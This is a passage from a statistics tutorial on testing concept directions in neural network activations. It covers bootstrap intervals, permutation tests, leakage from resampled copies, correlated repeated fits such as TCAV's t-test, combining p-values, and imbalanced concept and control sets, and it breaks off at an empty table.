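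The bird results are still informative as a group. If none of the 112 concepts were related to the activations, about four would reach the smallest possible p-value at each layer by chance. At layers where all 112 reached it, Benjamini-Hochberg would count all of them as significant, since 0.038 is below 0.05. At the two weaker layers, it could count the concepts with that p-value as significant only if at least 87 concepts had it. The maximum-statistic method could also have worked with 25 shuffles, by moving each image's full list of attributes together and recording the best accuracy over all concepts.

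When all images in a group share a label, shuffling images individually can give a misleadingly significant result, however many shuffles are used. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that can be assigned unambiguously to each bird species, so all images of a species have the same label, and they don't report grouping images by species. They had trained the network to tell species apart, which encourages images of one species to cluster in its activations. A classifier might therefore separate any set of species from the rest, such as those whose names begin with a letter from A to M, and a test that shuffles images individually would give a significant result. Shuffling labels between whole species would show whether white-breasted birds separate from the others better than a random set of species does.

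## Bootstrap resamples and repeated fits

A permutation test can show that a held-out AUC of 0.80 is better than chance, but not whether another 150 sentences would have given 0.70 or 0.90. The bootstrap estimates how much the AUC would vary between such samples. A bootstrap resample is a sample of the same size as the original, drawn from it with replacement, so some sentences appear several times and others not at all. The researcher draws thousands of resamples and computes the AUC on each. If the original sentences resemble the population they came from, the AUC varies across resamples roughly as it would across new data sets.

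A plain resample of the apology data contains 30 apologies on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The stratified bootstrap removes this variation by drawing 30 times from the apologies and 120 times from the controls, which suits a researcher who fixed the set sizes beforehand. The simplest 95% interval is the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled AUCs.

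### Resampling only the test sentences

In the simplest version, the researcher fits the direction once and resamples only the held-out sentences. The eight held-out sentences from earlier, with apologies at ranks 8, 7 and 5, are few enough for an exact calculation. Only one pair is in the wrong order, the apology ranked 5 and the control ranked 6. If a stratified resample contains that apology $a$ times out of 3 and that control $c$ times out of 5, then

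$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{ac}{15}.$$

Both counts follow binomial distributions. The AUC is 1 in 53% of resamples, and the percentile interval runs from 0.73 to 1.

The share of bootstrap resamples with an AUC of 0.5 or less is not a p-value, because the resamples keep each example's label. A p-value requires the AUCs that arise when the labels are meaningless, which the permutation test gets by shuffling them. Here the bootstrap share is 0.4%, while the exact permutation test gave a p-value of 3.6%. The bootstrap share is smaller because the resampled AUCs vary around the observed 0.933, close to the maximum of 1, and spread much less than the shuffled AUCs, which vary around 0.5.

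The percentile interval also fails when the separation is perfect. If all 6 held-out apologies score higher than all 24 controls, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. Six apologies are not enough to establish with certainty that the next one will also score higher than every control.

Because the direction stays fixed, this interval covers only the variation from sampling the test sentences. That is enough for a researcher who plans to use this particular vector. The interval leaves out how much the direction would change with other training sentences. To include that variation, the researcher has to refit the direction on each resample.

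### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose the researcher draws a resample of 150 sentences, then splits it into 120 for training and 30 for testing. The same sentence can now land on both sides. For any test draw, each of the 120 training draws has a 1 in 150 chance of being the same sentence, so the probability of at least one copy in the training set is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{150}\right)^{120} \approx 1 - e^{-0.8} \approx 0.55.$$

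About 55% of the test draws therefore have a copy in the training set. In the earlier example of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, a difference of means shifts each training sentence's score strongly towards its own class. An apology-control pair is ranked at random only if neither sentence has a copy in the training set, which happens for about 20% of pairs. Nearly all the others are ranked correctly, so the AUC is about 0.9 even though the activations contain no information about apologies.

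Medical researchers have made nearly the same mistake with oversampling, which adds artificial examples to the smaller class. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), Vandewiele and colleagues explain that oversampling before the split produces training examples that closely resemble test examples. They examined predictions of premature birth from a small public data set. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of one popular oversampling method, Vandewiele and colleagues found more than 20 studies whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split first. The survey also checked 71 papers that propose variants of the method. Of these, 34 state that they resampled only the training data, and 36 don't say whether they did.

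Leakage does more damage when a classifier can easily memorise examples. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage on eight tabular data sets. Reusing observations across the train-test split systematically raised the AUC, but even the most harmful leak, which encoded features using the labels of the whole data set, added only 2.4 percentage points on average. A classifier probably has much less room to memorise examples in a table with few columns than in activations with 4,096 dimensions.

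### Scoring the sentences that the resample missed

The remedy is to fit the direction on the whole resample and score only the sentences left out of it, called out-of-bag sentences, so that no scored sentence has a copy in the training data. A draw misses a given apology with probability 29/30, so 30 draws all miss it with probability $(29/30)^{30}$, or 0.36. A stratified resample of the apology data therefore leaves out about 11 apologies and 44 controls on average. The researcher computes a separate AUC for each resample and averages them, which avoids comparing scores from different directions.

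Repeated sentences make the fits noisier. In a difference of means, a sentence drawn three times gets three times the weight. The concept average has almost twice the variance it would have with 30 different apologies, so each fit is about as noisy as one that uses 15. Each fit in five-fold cross-validation uses 24, so the average out-of-bag AUC tends to be lower than the cross-validation AUC.

Near-copies cause the same problem as exact copies. If the sentences come from templates or prompts, the researcher should resample whole groups of sentences that share a template or prompt, so that the out-of-bag sentences come only from groups not used in the fit.

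The percentiles of the out-of-bag AUCs do not form a confidence interval for their average. Each AUC depends on only about 11 apologies, so individual values scatter widely, but averaging removes most of this scatter. For a proper interval, the researcher can draw outer resamples and run the entire cross-validation inside each one, keeping all copies of a sentence in one fold.

### Shuffling before or after the resample

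A permutation test accounts for the copies only if the researcher shuffles the labels before drawing the resample. On pure noise, the earlier faulty procedure, which resamples before splitting, gives a real AUC of about 0.9 because copies of a sentence always share a label. If the researcher shuffles the labels after resampling, two copies can get different labels. Memorising the training copy then no longer helps with the test copy, and the shuffled AUCs fall to about 0.5. The test will therefore usually report a significant result for noise.

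If the researcher shuffles the 150 original labels before resampling, every copy has the same label as its original. The shuffled AUCs also come out at about 0.9, and the test keeps its false positive rate. The earlier proof covers this case because each shuffle repeats the whole procedure, including the resampling. But the reported AUC of 0.9 is still badly inflated, and the test has less power because a real effect can't raise the AUC far above shuffled results that are already near the maximum.

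Out-of-bag scoring removes the inflation, but shuffling the labels after resampling can still put the same sentence in the training set once as an apology and once as a control, which never happens with the true labels.

### Why 500 fits are not 500 experiments

The AUCs from 500 bootstrap resamples all come from the same 150 sentences. If those sentences happen to separate better than usual, most of the AUCs will be too high, so they are not 500 independent measurements.

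Let each run have variance $s^2$ over all the data sets the researcher might have collected, and let any two runs on the same data have correlation $r$. The variance of the average of $R$ runs is the sum of $R$ variances and $R(R-1)$ covariances, divided by $R^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{T}) = \frac{R s^2 + R(R-1)\, r s^2}{R^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{R}\right].$$

More runs shrink the second term, but the first stays at $r s^2$ however many the researcher adds. Only more sentences can reduce it.

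A t-test divides the sample variance of the runs by $R$. That goes wrong twice. It leaves out the term $r s^2$, and the sample variance is itself too small, with an expected value of $s^2(1-r)$, because runs on the same data vary less than runs on different data. Nadeau and Bengio build on a lemma about the mean and sample variance of equally correlated runs in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. The true standard error exceeds the one in the t-test by a factor of about

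$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{R\,r}{1-r}} .$$

For 500 normally distributed runs and a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, this gives:

| Correlation between runs | True standard error relative to the t-test's | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 67 | 98% |

Adding runs raises the t-test's false positive rate. When the correlation between runs is 0.5, the rate is about 51% with ten runs and 93% with 500. If single-run AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.06 and the same correlation, the average of 500 runs has a true standard error of 0.042, but the t-test uses 0.0019. An average AUC of 0.51 would then be a quarter of a standard error above chance, but the t-test would treat it as five standard errors above.

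A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible assumption. Even if the activations are pure noise, difference-of-means vectors from two resamples of the apology data have an average cosine similarity of about 0.51, because the resamples share many sentences. Two unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. A direction may therefore look stable across resamples only because they reuse the same data.

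The researcher can't estimate $r$ from the runs either, because a single data set shows how much the runs differ from each other but not the error they share. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. Nadeau and Bengio's practical correction replaces $1/R$ with $1/R + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, which amounts to assuming that $r$ equals the share of examples held out, or 0.2 for an 80/20 split. If the real correlation is 0.5, the corrected standard error is only half the true one.

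The safest approach is to average the runs within each independent unit before testing. For example, *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* uses five splits and three models on each of eight data sets, averages the 15 results for each data set, and tests only the eight averages.

### The t-test in TCAV

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is the best-known method that applies a t-test to repeated fits. Kim and colleagues use it to measure whether a concept affects a network's predictions for a class. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the "striped" direction raises the network's output for zebra. They fit the direction many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, to test whether the mean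 score differs from 0.5.

Every fit uses the same concept images. Suppose these are 30 random pictures with nothing in common, and each batch also contains 30 pictures. With a difference of means, half the variance of every vector comes from the average of the 30 "concept" pictures, which all 500 vectors share, so any two vectors have a correlation of about 0.5. If the shared average points slightly towards "zebra", most of the 500 scores will be above 0.5, and the t-test will give a tiny p-value for a concept that doesn't exist.

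Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried TCAV's t-test on GoogLeNet, an image network, with two pairings they expected to show no effect: colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. The test gave a significant result every time, even after a Bonferroni correction. Their alternative, Robust CAV, takes a finite step along the direction instead of using the derivative, and compares the result with those from directions fitted to shuffled concept labels. It gave significant results in 5% of the apron tests and 13% of the shark tests before correction, and in none after.

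They also varied the score and the test separately, for textures and sharks without correction:

| Test | Robust CAV's score | TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Replacing the t-test helped with either score, but a permutation test on TCAV's own score still gave significant results in 60% of cases. This is consistent with the guaranteed 5% false positive rate, which holds only when the concept labels have no relation to the activations, because an image network certainly distinguishes stripes from dots. A true "striped" direction can therefore affect the shark score differently from the shuffled directions, even if the network doesn't rely on stripes to recognise sharks. Shuffling concept labels suits these tests of class sensitivity less well than it suits a test of separation.

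The evidence is also limited. Pfau and colleagues tested five layers, and their percentages fit one significant result in 20 colour tests (5%) and two in 15 texture tests (13%), with four colours and three textures per layer. Even if all 35 tests were independent, finding no significant results after correction would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. They also had no ground truth, since GoogLeNet might really use texture to recognise sharks. The evidence that the t-test fails completely is much stronger than the evidence for the alternative's exact error rate.

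In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to a network that classifies recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They found that the scores clearly violated the t-test's assumption of normality, so they used the Mann-Whitney test instead to compare each concept's scores with those of random examples. They used 50 random concepts, up to 40 examples per concept and a Bonferroni correction.

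Comparing with random concepts is better than comparing with 0.5, because it shows what scores meaningless vectors produce in the same network. The results were also plausible. Activity in the right motor cortex, which controls the left hand, had a positive effect on predictions of left-fist movement at all five layers tested, while activity in the primary visual cortex had no significant effect at any of them. But although the Mann-Whitney test doesn't assume normality, it still requires independent scores, and repeated fits to the same concept examples don't provide them. A stricter version would average all the runs for each concept and rank that average among the 50 averages for random concepts. Its smallest possible p-value would be 1/51, or about 0.02, which could not remain significant after correction for many concepts and layers.

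### How much concept vectors vary

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) study how this variation changes when the concept examples stay fixed and the number $N$ of random examples increases. They prove that, for penalised logistic regression under mild conditions, the variance of the vector, summed over its dimensions, eventually falls in proportion to $1/N$. Their experiments on images, tabular data and text broadly agree, although in one image network the variance rose until there were about 200 random images and then fell.

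This is only the variance from choosing the random examples. For a difference of means, the total is easy to write down. If both sets scatter equally, with total variance $V$ across all dimensions, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(w_{\text{DM}}) = V\left(\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{120}\right)$$

for the apology data. The apologies contribute 80% of it. Increasing the controls from 120 to 1,200 would remove most of the controls' share but reduce the total by only 18%.

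Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score, unlike that of the vector, often stops falling as $N$ grows. They attribute this to images whose directional derivative is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign, and the score counts only signs. They recommend dividing the random examples into $s$ separate batches, fitting a vector to each and averaging the scores. They conjecture that this reduces the variance in proportion to $1/s$, and their experiments support it. Their reasoning assumes that the batches are independent, which is true only when the concept examples are held fixed, so averaging over batches can't remove errors from an unrepresentative concept set.

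Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split the data. They treat both sets as random and model the derivative for one image as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. A single vector fitted to all the data then gives a positive sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$. Each of $s$ smaller batches gives one with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N/s}\,\mu/\sigma)$, which is closer to 0.5 because its vector is noisier. Their formulas give these values for five batches:

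| Signal strength $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma$ | Mean score, one vector | Mean score, five batches | Variance, one vector | Variance, five batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.133 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

Splitting makes the score of a neutral concept much more stable, but it makes the score of a strong concept less decisive and more variable. Schnoor and colleagues propose keeping one vector and replacing the yes-or-no sign with a smooth function, so that a derivative near zero counts as about half a vote. In their model, a suitable function gives the same average score as splitting, with no more variance.

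They also tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the data for each setting. The variance of the vector fell roughly as $1/N$, but the variance of the score for a whole species fell more slowly. One reason is that every photograph of a species is scored with the same vector, so the errors in the scores are correlated. Scoring more photographs doesn't remove this correlation, and neither does adding resamples.

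According to both analyses, one fit to all the data gives a better concept direction for later use than several fits to parts of it. The analyses differ only on scores that count signs.

### Averaging first, then comparing

The sound way to combine repeated fits with a permutation test is to use their average out-of-bag AUC as the test statistic. The researcher first computes this average over $R$ resamples with the true labels. For each shuffle, the researcher relabels the 150 sentences once, runs all $R$ resamples with those labels and averages again. The usual formula then gives the p-value from these averages.

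The shuffled averages have the same correlation between runs as the real average, so the test doesn't require an estimate of $r$. Two shortcuts make these correlations differ. The table assumes 500 resamples, normally distributed results, a correlation of 0.5 and a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold.

| What the researcher compares with the real average | Standard deviation | False positive rate |
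|---|---|---|
| Averages of 500 resamples that share one shuffle | $0.71\,s$ | 5% |
| Averages of 500 resamples, each with its own shuffle | $0.045\,s$ | 46% |
| Single resamples, each with its own shuffle | $s$ | 1% |

It is easy to put the shuffle inside the inner loop by mistake, which gives each resample its own shuffle. The different shuffles then cancel out in the average, so the null distribution becomes far too narrow. Comparing the real average with single shuffled runs is safe but loses statistical power. The shuffle should also stay fixed across any other repetition that reuses the data, such as repeatedly drawing 30 of the 120 controls to match the number of apologies.

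A small number of resamples can be enough. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of 20 runs has a variance of $0.525\,s^2$, and infinitely many runs would reduce it only to $0.5\,s^2$. With 999 shuffles, increasing the number of resamples from 20 to 500 would raise the number of fits from 20,000 to 500,000 for almost no gain. Ridge regression can again avoid most of the refitting if the researcher draws the resamples without using the labels and keeps the same ones for every shuffle.

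*Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) analyses the gain from averaging test statistics over random splits of the data when the statistics are normally distributed. If one split has a 50% chance of detecting an effect, and statistics from different splits have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over many splits raises the chance to about 75%. Averaging also makes results easier to reproduce, because in this example two researchers who each used one random split of the same data would reach opposite conclusions a third of the time.

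### Why an average of p-values is not a p-value

Instead of averaging AUCs, a researcher might compute a separate p-value for each split and average those. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, explain that the average is not necessarily a p-value. For example, let $p_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, as a p-value is when the null hypothesis holds. Let $p_2 = 0.1 - p_1$ whenever $p_1$ is at most 0.1, and $p_2 = p_1$ otherwise. Then $p_2$ is also uniform, so both are valid p-values. But their average is 0.05 whenever $p_1$ is at most 0.1, so a test at the 0.05 threshold rejects a true null hypothesis 10% of the time.

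Doubling the average always makes it valid, however the p-values depend on one another. Vovk and Wang trace this result to Rüschendorf. To see why it holds, take the function

$$f(p) = \max\!\left(0,\; 2 - \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

for a threshold $\alpha$ of at most 0.5. It is at least 1 whenever $p \le \alpha$, and because it is convex, its value at the average $\bar{p}$ can't exceed the average of its values at the separate p-values. For a uniform p-value, the expected value of $f$ is the area of a triangle with height 2 and base $2\alpha$, which is $2\alpha$. Therefore

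$$P(\bar{p} \le \alpha) \le E[f(\bar{p})] \le 2\alpha ,$$

and $2\bar{p}$ is a valid p-value. The example with $p_1$ and $p_2$ reaches this limit, so no smaller factor works in general.

P-values from repeated random splits are exchangeable, so swapping $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the example doesn't change their joint distribution. The plain average must still be doubled. But according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), exchangeability lets the researcher compute the running average after each split and double the smallest one instead.

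The median p-value must also be doubled. In *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008), Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann call relying on one random split a "p-value lottery", because another split of the same data can change the result drastically. They combine many splits by taking a quantile of the p-values and dividing it by the quantile's level, which doubles the median. If twice the median is at most $\alpha$, at least half the p-values are at most $\alpha/2$. Under the null hypothesis, the expected share of such p-values is at most $\alpha/2$, so the share reaches one half with probability at most $\alpha$. Searching for the most favourable quantile level above 0.05 requires multiplying the result by a further factor of about 4.

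Suppose four splits give p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.15. Twice the average is 0.12. Twice the median, taking the lower of the two middle values, is 0.06. The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by four, giving 0.04. Each method is valid only if the researcher chooses it before seeing the p-values. These rules are most useful when only the p-values are available. A researcher who has the activations can instead average the AUCs across splits and test that average by shuffling the labels, without doubling the resulting p-value.

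### Eight reasoning operations in three language models

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reported both a bootstrap interval and a permutation test in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, a study of language models that reason in writing. They divided the reasoning into short spans and used GPT-5 to label each with one of eight operations, such as recall, deduction or arithmetic. The labels matched the human majority on 64 of 84 spans. In each of three models, they reduced the activations to seven dimensions using only the training spans, then fitted a direction for each operation against the other seven. They used up to 300 training spans and 60 test spans per operation.

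The intervals come from 5,000 stratified resamples of the test spans, with the directions held fixed. Each resample gave an AUC averaged over a range of middle layers. With two ways of representing a span, there were 48 intervals, all above 0.5. The lowest, for translating a problem statement into a formula in Qwen2.5-7B, ran from 0.77 to 0.86.

The permutation tests shuffled the training labels 1,000 times, used each shuffle at every layer, refitted the directions and averaged over the same layers. The test labels can validly stay fixed because reorderings within the training set also form a group. All 96 tests, which covered the AUC and a precision-recall measure, gave p-values below 0.001, so no shuffle in any test matched the real result.

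The intervals can show differences between models when the p-values are the same. With activations averaged over each span, the AUC for translating statements into formulas was 0.947 in Qwen3-8B (interval 0.921 to 0.969) and 0.854 in Qwen2.5-7B (interval 0.804 to 0.898). Both p-values were at the minimum that 1,000 shuffles allow.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. They omit the variation from fitting the directions, and Jeong and colleagues resampled spans individually although many spans can come from the same question. The training and test sets also overlapped, with 14 of the 608 questions for Qwen3-8B appearing in both. Resampling and shuffling whole questions would account for the grouping, but it is unlikely to bring any of the 48 intervals down to chance, since the lowest starts at 0.77.

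## Concept and control sets of unequal size

The apology data contain four controls for every apology. Such imbalances are common because almost any sentence can serve as a control, while examples of a particular concept take effort to find or write.

### Accuracy and the majority baseline

On a dataset of 30 apologies and 120 controls, a probe that labels every sentence a control has an accuracy of 80%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and, because all its scores are tied, an AUC of 0.5. If a second probe correctly labels 20 of the apologies and mislabels 12 of the controls, it classifies 128 sentences correctly. Its accuracy is then 85.3%, only about five points higher than the first probe's, but its balanced accuracy is 78.3%, about 28 points higher.

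A permutation test on plain accuracy is still valid, because it compares 85.3% with the accuracies that shuffled labels produce on the same unequal sets. If the researcher keeps the probe's 32 "apology" predictions and shuffles only the labels, an average of 6.4 of those 32 sentences carry the "apology" label, and the average accuracy is 67.2%. Fewer than one shuffle in a billion would match the 20 sentences that have the "apology" label in the real data. Balanced accuracy gives the same p-value here, because with the predictions fixed, both measures depend only on how many apologies the probe correctly identifies.

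The two measures can disagree when the researcher refits the probe after every shuffle. When there is little signal, an unweighted probe classifies almost every example as a control, so the shuffled accuracies are close to the majority baseline of 80%. Accuracy on the real labels may barely exceed that even when the signal is moderate. The table assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread in both sets.

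| AUC | Highest possible accuracy | Apologies caught at that threshold | Balanced accuracy with a halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80.0% | 0 of 30 | 57.1% |
| 0.70 | 80.3% | 2 of 30 | 64.5% |
| 0.80 | 82.6% | 9 of 30 | 72.4% |
| 0.90 | 87.3% | 17 of 30 | 81.8% |

At an AUC of 0.70, the most accurate threshold correctly identifies two apologies, and a permutation test could hardly distinguish its 80.3% accuracy from the 80% majority baseline. A threshold halfway between the two average scores would correctly classify 64.5% of the apologies and 64.5% of the controls. Its overall accuracy would therefore be 64.5%, well below the majority baseline, although it is much better at detecting apologies. Schnoor and colleagues note that as the imbalance grows without limit, the error of always choosing the larger class falls to zero.

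### What extra controls add

The expected AUC doesn't depend on the set sizes, but its precision does. For a fixed direction and scores without ties, the null variance has an exact formula. Let $N = n_1 + n_0$. Under the null hypothesis, the ranks of the concept examples are a random draw of $n_1$ numbers from $1, \dots, N$. Those numbers have variance $(N^2-1)/12$, and drawing without replacement multiplies the variance of their sum $R$ by $n_0/(N-1)$:

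$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = n_1 \cdot \frac{N^2-1}{12} \cdot \frac{n_0}{N-1} = \frac{n_1 n_0 (N+1)}{12}.$$

The AUC is $R$ minus a constant, divided by $n_1 n_0$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{AUC}) = \frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0} \approx \frac{1}{12}\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right).$$

The smaller set contributes most of the variance. For several designs, the table gives the standard deviation, the AUC needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, and the power for three true AUCs. The power figures again assume normal scores with equal spread.

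| Apologies and controls | Standard deviation | AUC required | Power at 0.60 | Power at 0.65 | Power at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 0.075 | 0.62 | 37% | 65% | 87% |
| 30 and 120 | 0.059 | 0.60 | 52% | 83% | 97% |
| 30 and 1,200 | 0.053 | 0.59 | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| 75 and 75 | 0.047 | 0.58 | 68% | 95% | over 99% |
| 60 and 120 | 0.046 | 0.58 | 71% | 96% | over 99% |

Going from 30 controls to 120 lowers the standard deviation by about a fifth. Adding another 1,080 lowers it by only a tenth more, and no number of controls can bring it below $1/\sqrt{360}$, or 0.053. Thirty apologies with unlimited controls therefore give about the same standard deviation as 60 apologies with 60 controls. With 120 controls already in hand, finding 30 more apologies would lower the standard deviation more than adding any number of controls.

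Equal sets are best if the total is fixed, as the row for 75 and 75 illustrates, but this does not justify discarding controls the researcher already has. Cutting the 120 controls to 30 would reduce the power at an AUC of 0.65 from 83% to 65%.

When controls are easier to find than concept examples, it makes sense to collect more of them, at least up to a point. Schnoor and colleagues instead call equal sets natural, because non-concept examples are typically easy to obtain. If finding an apology takes $c$ times as much work as finding a control, the variance formula gives the lowest variance for a given amount of work at $\sqrt{c}$ controls per apology. If an apology takes nine times as much work, the best ratio is three controls per apology.

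### Planning a test and reading a non-significant result

The same formulas give the number of sentences a planned test needs. To detect a true AUC of 0.60 with 80% power, the researcher needs about 100 apologies and 100 controls, or 64 apologies and 256 controls. Even with unlimited controls, the researcher needs about 51 apologies. These counts assume a fixed direction and exclude the sentences used to fit it. With cross-validation and refitting, the researcher can use the standard deviation of the shuffled AUCs instead of the one from the formula.

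A non-significant result is hard to interpret without a confidence interval. Suppose 30 apologies and 120 controls give an AUC of 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.15. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with both no separation and a useful degree of separation. Now suppose 300 apologies and 1,200 controls give an AUC of 0.51, with a p-value of about 0.30 and an interval from 0.47 to 0.55. This result is also non-significant, but it rules out anything beyond a very weak separation along that direction. A different direction might still separate the sets.

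### How imbalance changes the threshold and the direction

The intercept of an unweighted logistic regression shifts with the class shares. If the model describes the data correctly, having 30 apologies and 120 controls adds $\log(30/120) = -1.39$ to the log odds. The probe then classifies a sentence as an apology only if its activation is more than four times as likely among apologies as among controls. With 1,200 controls, it would have to be more than forty times as likely. The class shares affect only the threshold in this case, not the direction.

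Wenkmann and Garreau study how concept vectors vary in the extreme case, where the number $N$ of controls grows without limit. They motivate this case with Broden, a collection of labelled images that has about 50 examples of a typical concept, whereas random images are practically unlimited. Their theorem assumes that the vector converges and that $N$ times the exponential of the intercept approaches a constant, so the intercept falls roughly like $-\log N$. They check both assumptions numerically.

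In that limit, the concept examples affect the direction only through their average. During fitting, each concept example is weighted by the probability of "control" that the probe wrongly gives it. As the intercept falls, this probability approaches 1 for every concept example, so their weights become equal. Two concept sets with the same average but different shapes would therefore give the same direction. The apology data are far from this limit, because the controls would have to surround the average apology, and 120 points can't surround anything in 4,096 dimensions.

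The difference of means has a less obvious problem with its threshold. In the earlier example, each of the 4,096 numbers varies independently with variance 1. If the true averages differ by a vector with a squared length of 60, the fitted direction separates new sentences well, with an AUC of 0.997. But a threshold halfway between the two training averages correctly classifies only 8% of new apologies.

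The average of 30 apologies is noisier than the average of 120 controls. Noise adds about 137 to a new sentence's squared distance from the apology average and 34 to its squared distance from the control average. A new apology is therefore usually closer to the control average, unless the true squared difference between the two averages exceeds 102. When the sets are the same size, the two noise terms cancel.

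FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, places the threshold at the average of all the pooled activations. For sets of equal size this is the halfway point, but with 30 apologies and 120 controls it is only a fifth of the way from the average control to the average apology. In the example, this threshold catches 99.9% of new apologies and wrongly flags 21% of new controls. It does better than the halfway threshold because the noise in the pooled average is unrelated to the noise in the direction. Setting the threshold halfway between the average *held-out* scores would do better still, catching about 98% of apologies and flagging about 2% of controls.

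The effect will usually be smaller in real activations, but a balanced accuracy near 50% alongside a high AUC still suggests that the threshold is poorly placed.

### Class weights, undersampling and oversampling

Class weights multiply each apology's contribution to the loss by 2.5 and each control's by 0.625, so that both sets have a total weight of 75. This moves the threshold back without discarding any sentences. Weights can also change the direction of a penalised probe, but they have almost no effect on the direction when the penalty is very light, because the probe then tends toward the maximum-margin direction.

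Weights also rule out using the shortcut for ridge regression, because they depend on the labels. If the test statistic is AUC, an unweighted ridge probe is usually better, since AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Undersampling drops controls until the sets are equal. For a difference of means, suppose the researcher draws 30 of the 120 controls at random, fits a direction, repeats this $D$ times and averages the directions. If both sets have total variance $V$, the variance of the average is

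$$V\left[\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{120} + \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{30} - \frac{1}{120}\right)\right].$$

A difference of means computed from a single random draw of controls has 60% more variance than one computed from all 150 sentences, and it also depends on which controls were drawn. Averaging over ten draws reduces the excess variance to 6%. Averaging over infinitely many would give exactly the difference of means for the full sets, so repeated undersampling has no advantage for this direction. It makes more sense for an SVM or logistic regression, because each fit then gets sets of equal size while the average still uses all the controls.

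There is no reason to undersample the held-out controls when computing AUC, because the average AUC over all possible draws of 30 of the 120 controls equals the AUC from all 120.

Oversampling instead repeats examples from the smaller set. Using each apology four times gives the same loss as giving it four times the weight of a control, so exact copies add no information. Copies can leak across folds, and they also cause errors if the researcher treats them as new sentences. The data then appear to contain 120 apologies and 120 controls, and the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.037 instead of the correct 0.059. Copies therefore belong only in the training folds.

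### Why precision-recall area depends on the set sizes

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are apologies, and recall is the share of apologies that the probe flags. If the probe flags a share $t$ of the apologies and a share $f$ of the controls, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,n_1}{t\,n_1 + f\,n_0}.$$

The number of controls appears in the denominator, so precision changes even when the probe and both of its error rates stay the same. With the earlier probe, $t$ is two thirds and $f$ is 10%:

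| Controls for 30 apologies | False alarms | Precision | Area expected from random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 87.0% | about 0.50 |
| 120 | 12 | 62.5% | about 0.20 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 14.3% | about 0.02 |

Precision falls in this way at every recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve also falls. An area of 0.40 could be below chance for one concept and far above it for another. A permutation test of the area remains valid because every shuffle keeps the set sizes the same. To compare concepts with different set sizes, the researcher should choose one reference ratio and recompute the precision for it from $t$ and $f$.

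That ratio could be the one expected in use. If one sentence in 1,000 is an apology, the same probe has a precision of 0.7%, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The AUC would be the same as in the original test and would not reflect the low precision.

### When one set is more varied than the other

Controls are often more varied than concept examples. If the concept is apology, for example, almost any other text can be a control. A difference in spread violates the null hypothesis of the permutation test even if the AUC is exactly 0.5. In that case the direction doesn't separate the sets, but the test may reject at a rate above or below 5%.

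Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, work out what happens in large samples. Suppose the statistic is the difference between the two average scores, the true averages are equal, and the variances are $v_1$ for the concept set and $v_0$ for the controls. The actual variance of the statistic and its variance under shuffling are

$$\frac{v_1}{n_1} + \frac{v_0}{n_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{v_1}{n_0} + \frac{v_0}{n_1}.$$

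Shuffling mixes the two sets, so each set's variance is divided by the other set's size instead of its own. This makes no difference if the sets have equal sizes or equal variances, a condition that *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) also derives. Otherwise, the test is too strict if the larger set varies more, because the shuffled results spread too widely, and too lenient if the smaller set varies more.

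The effect is milder for AUC. The next table gives approximate rejection rates for a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold with a fixed direction. The scores are normally distributed, with equal means and a standard deviation twice as large in one set as in the other.

| Apologies and controls | More varied set | Test of average scores | Test of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
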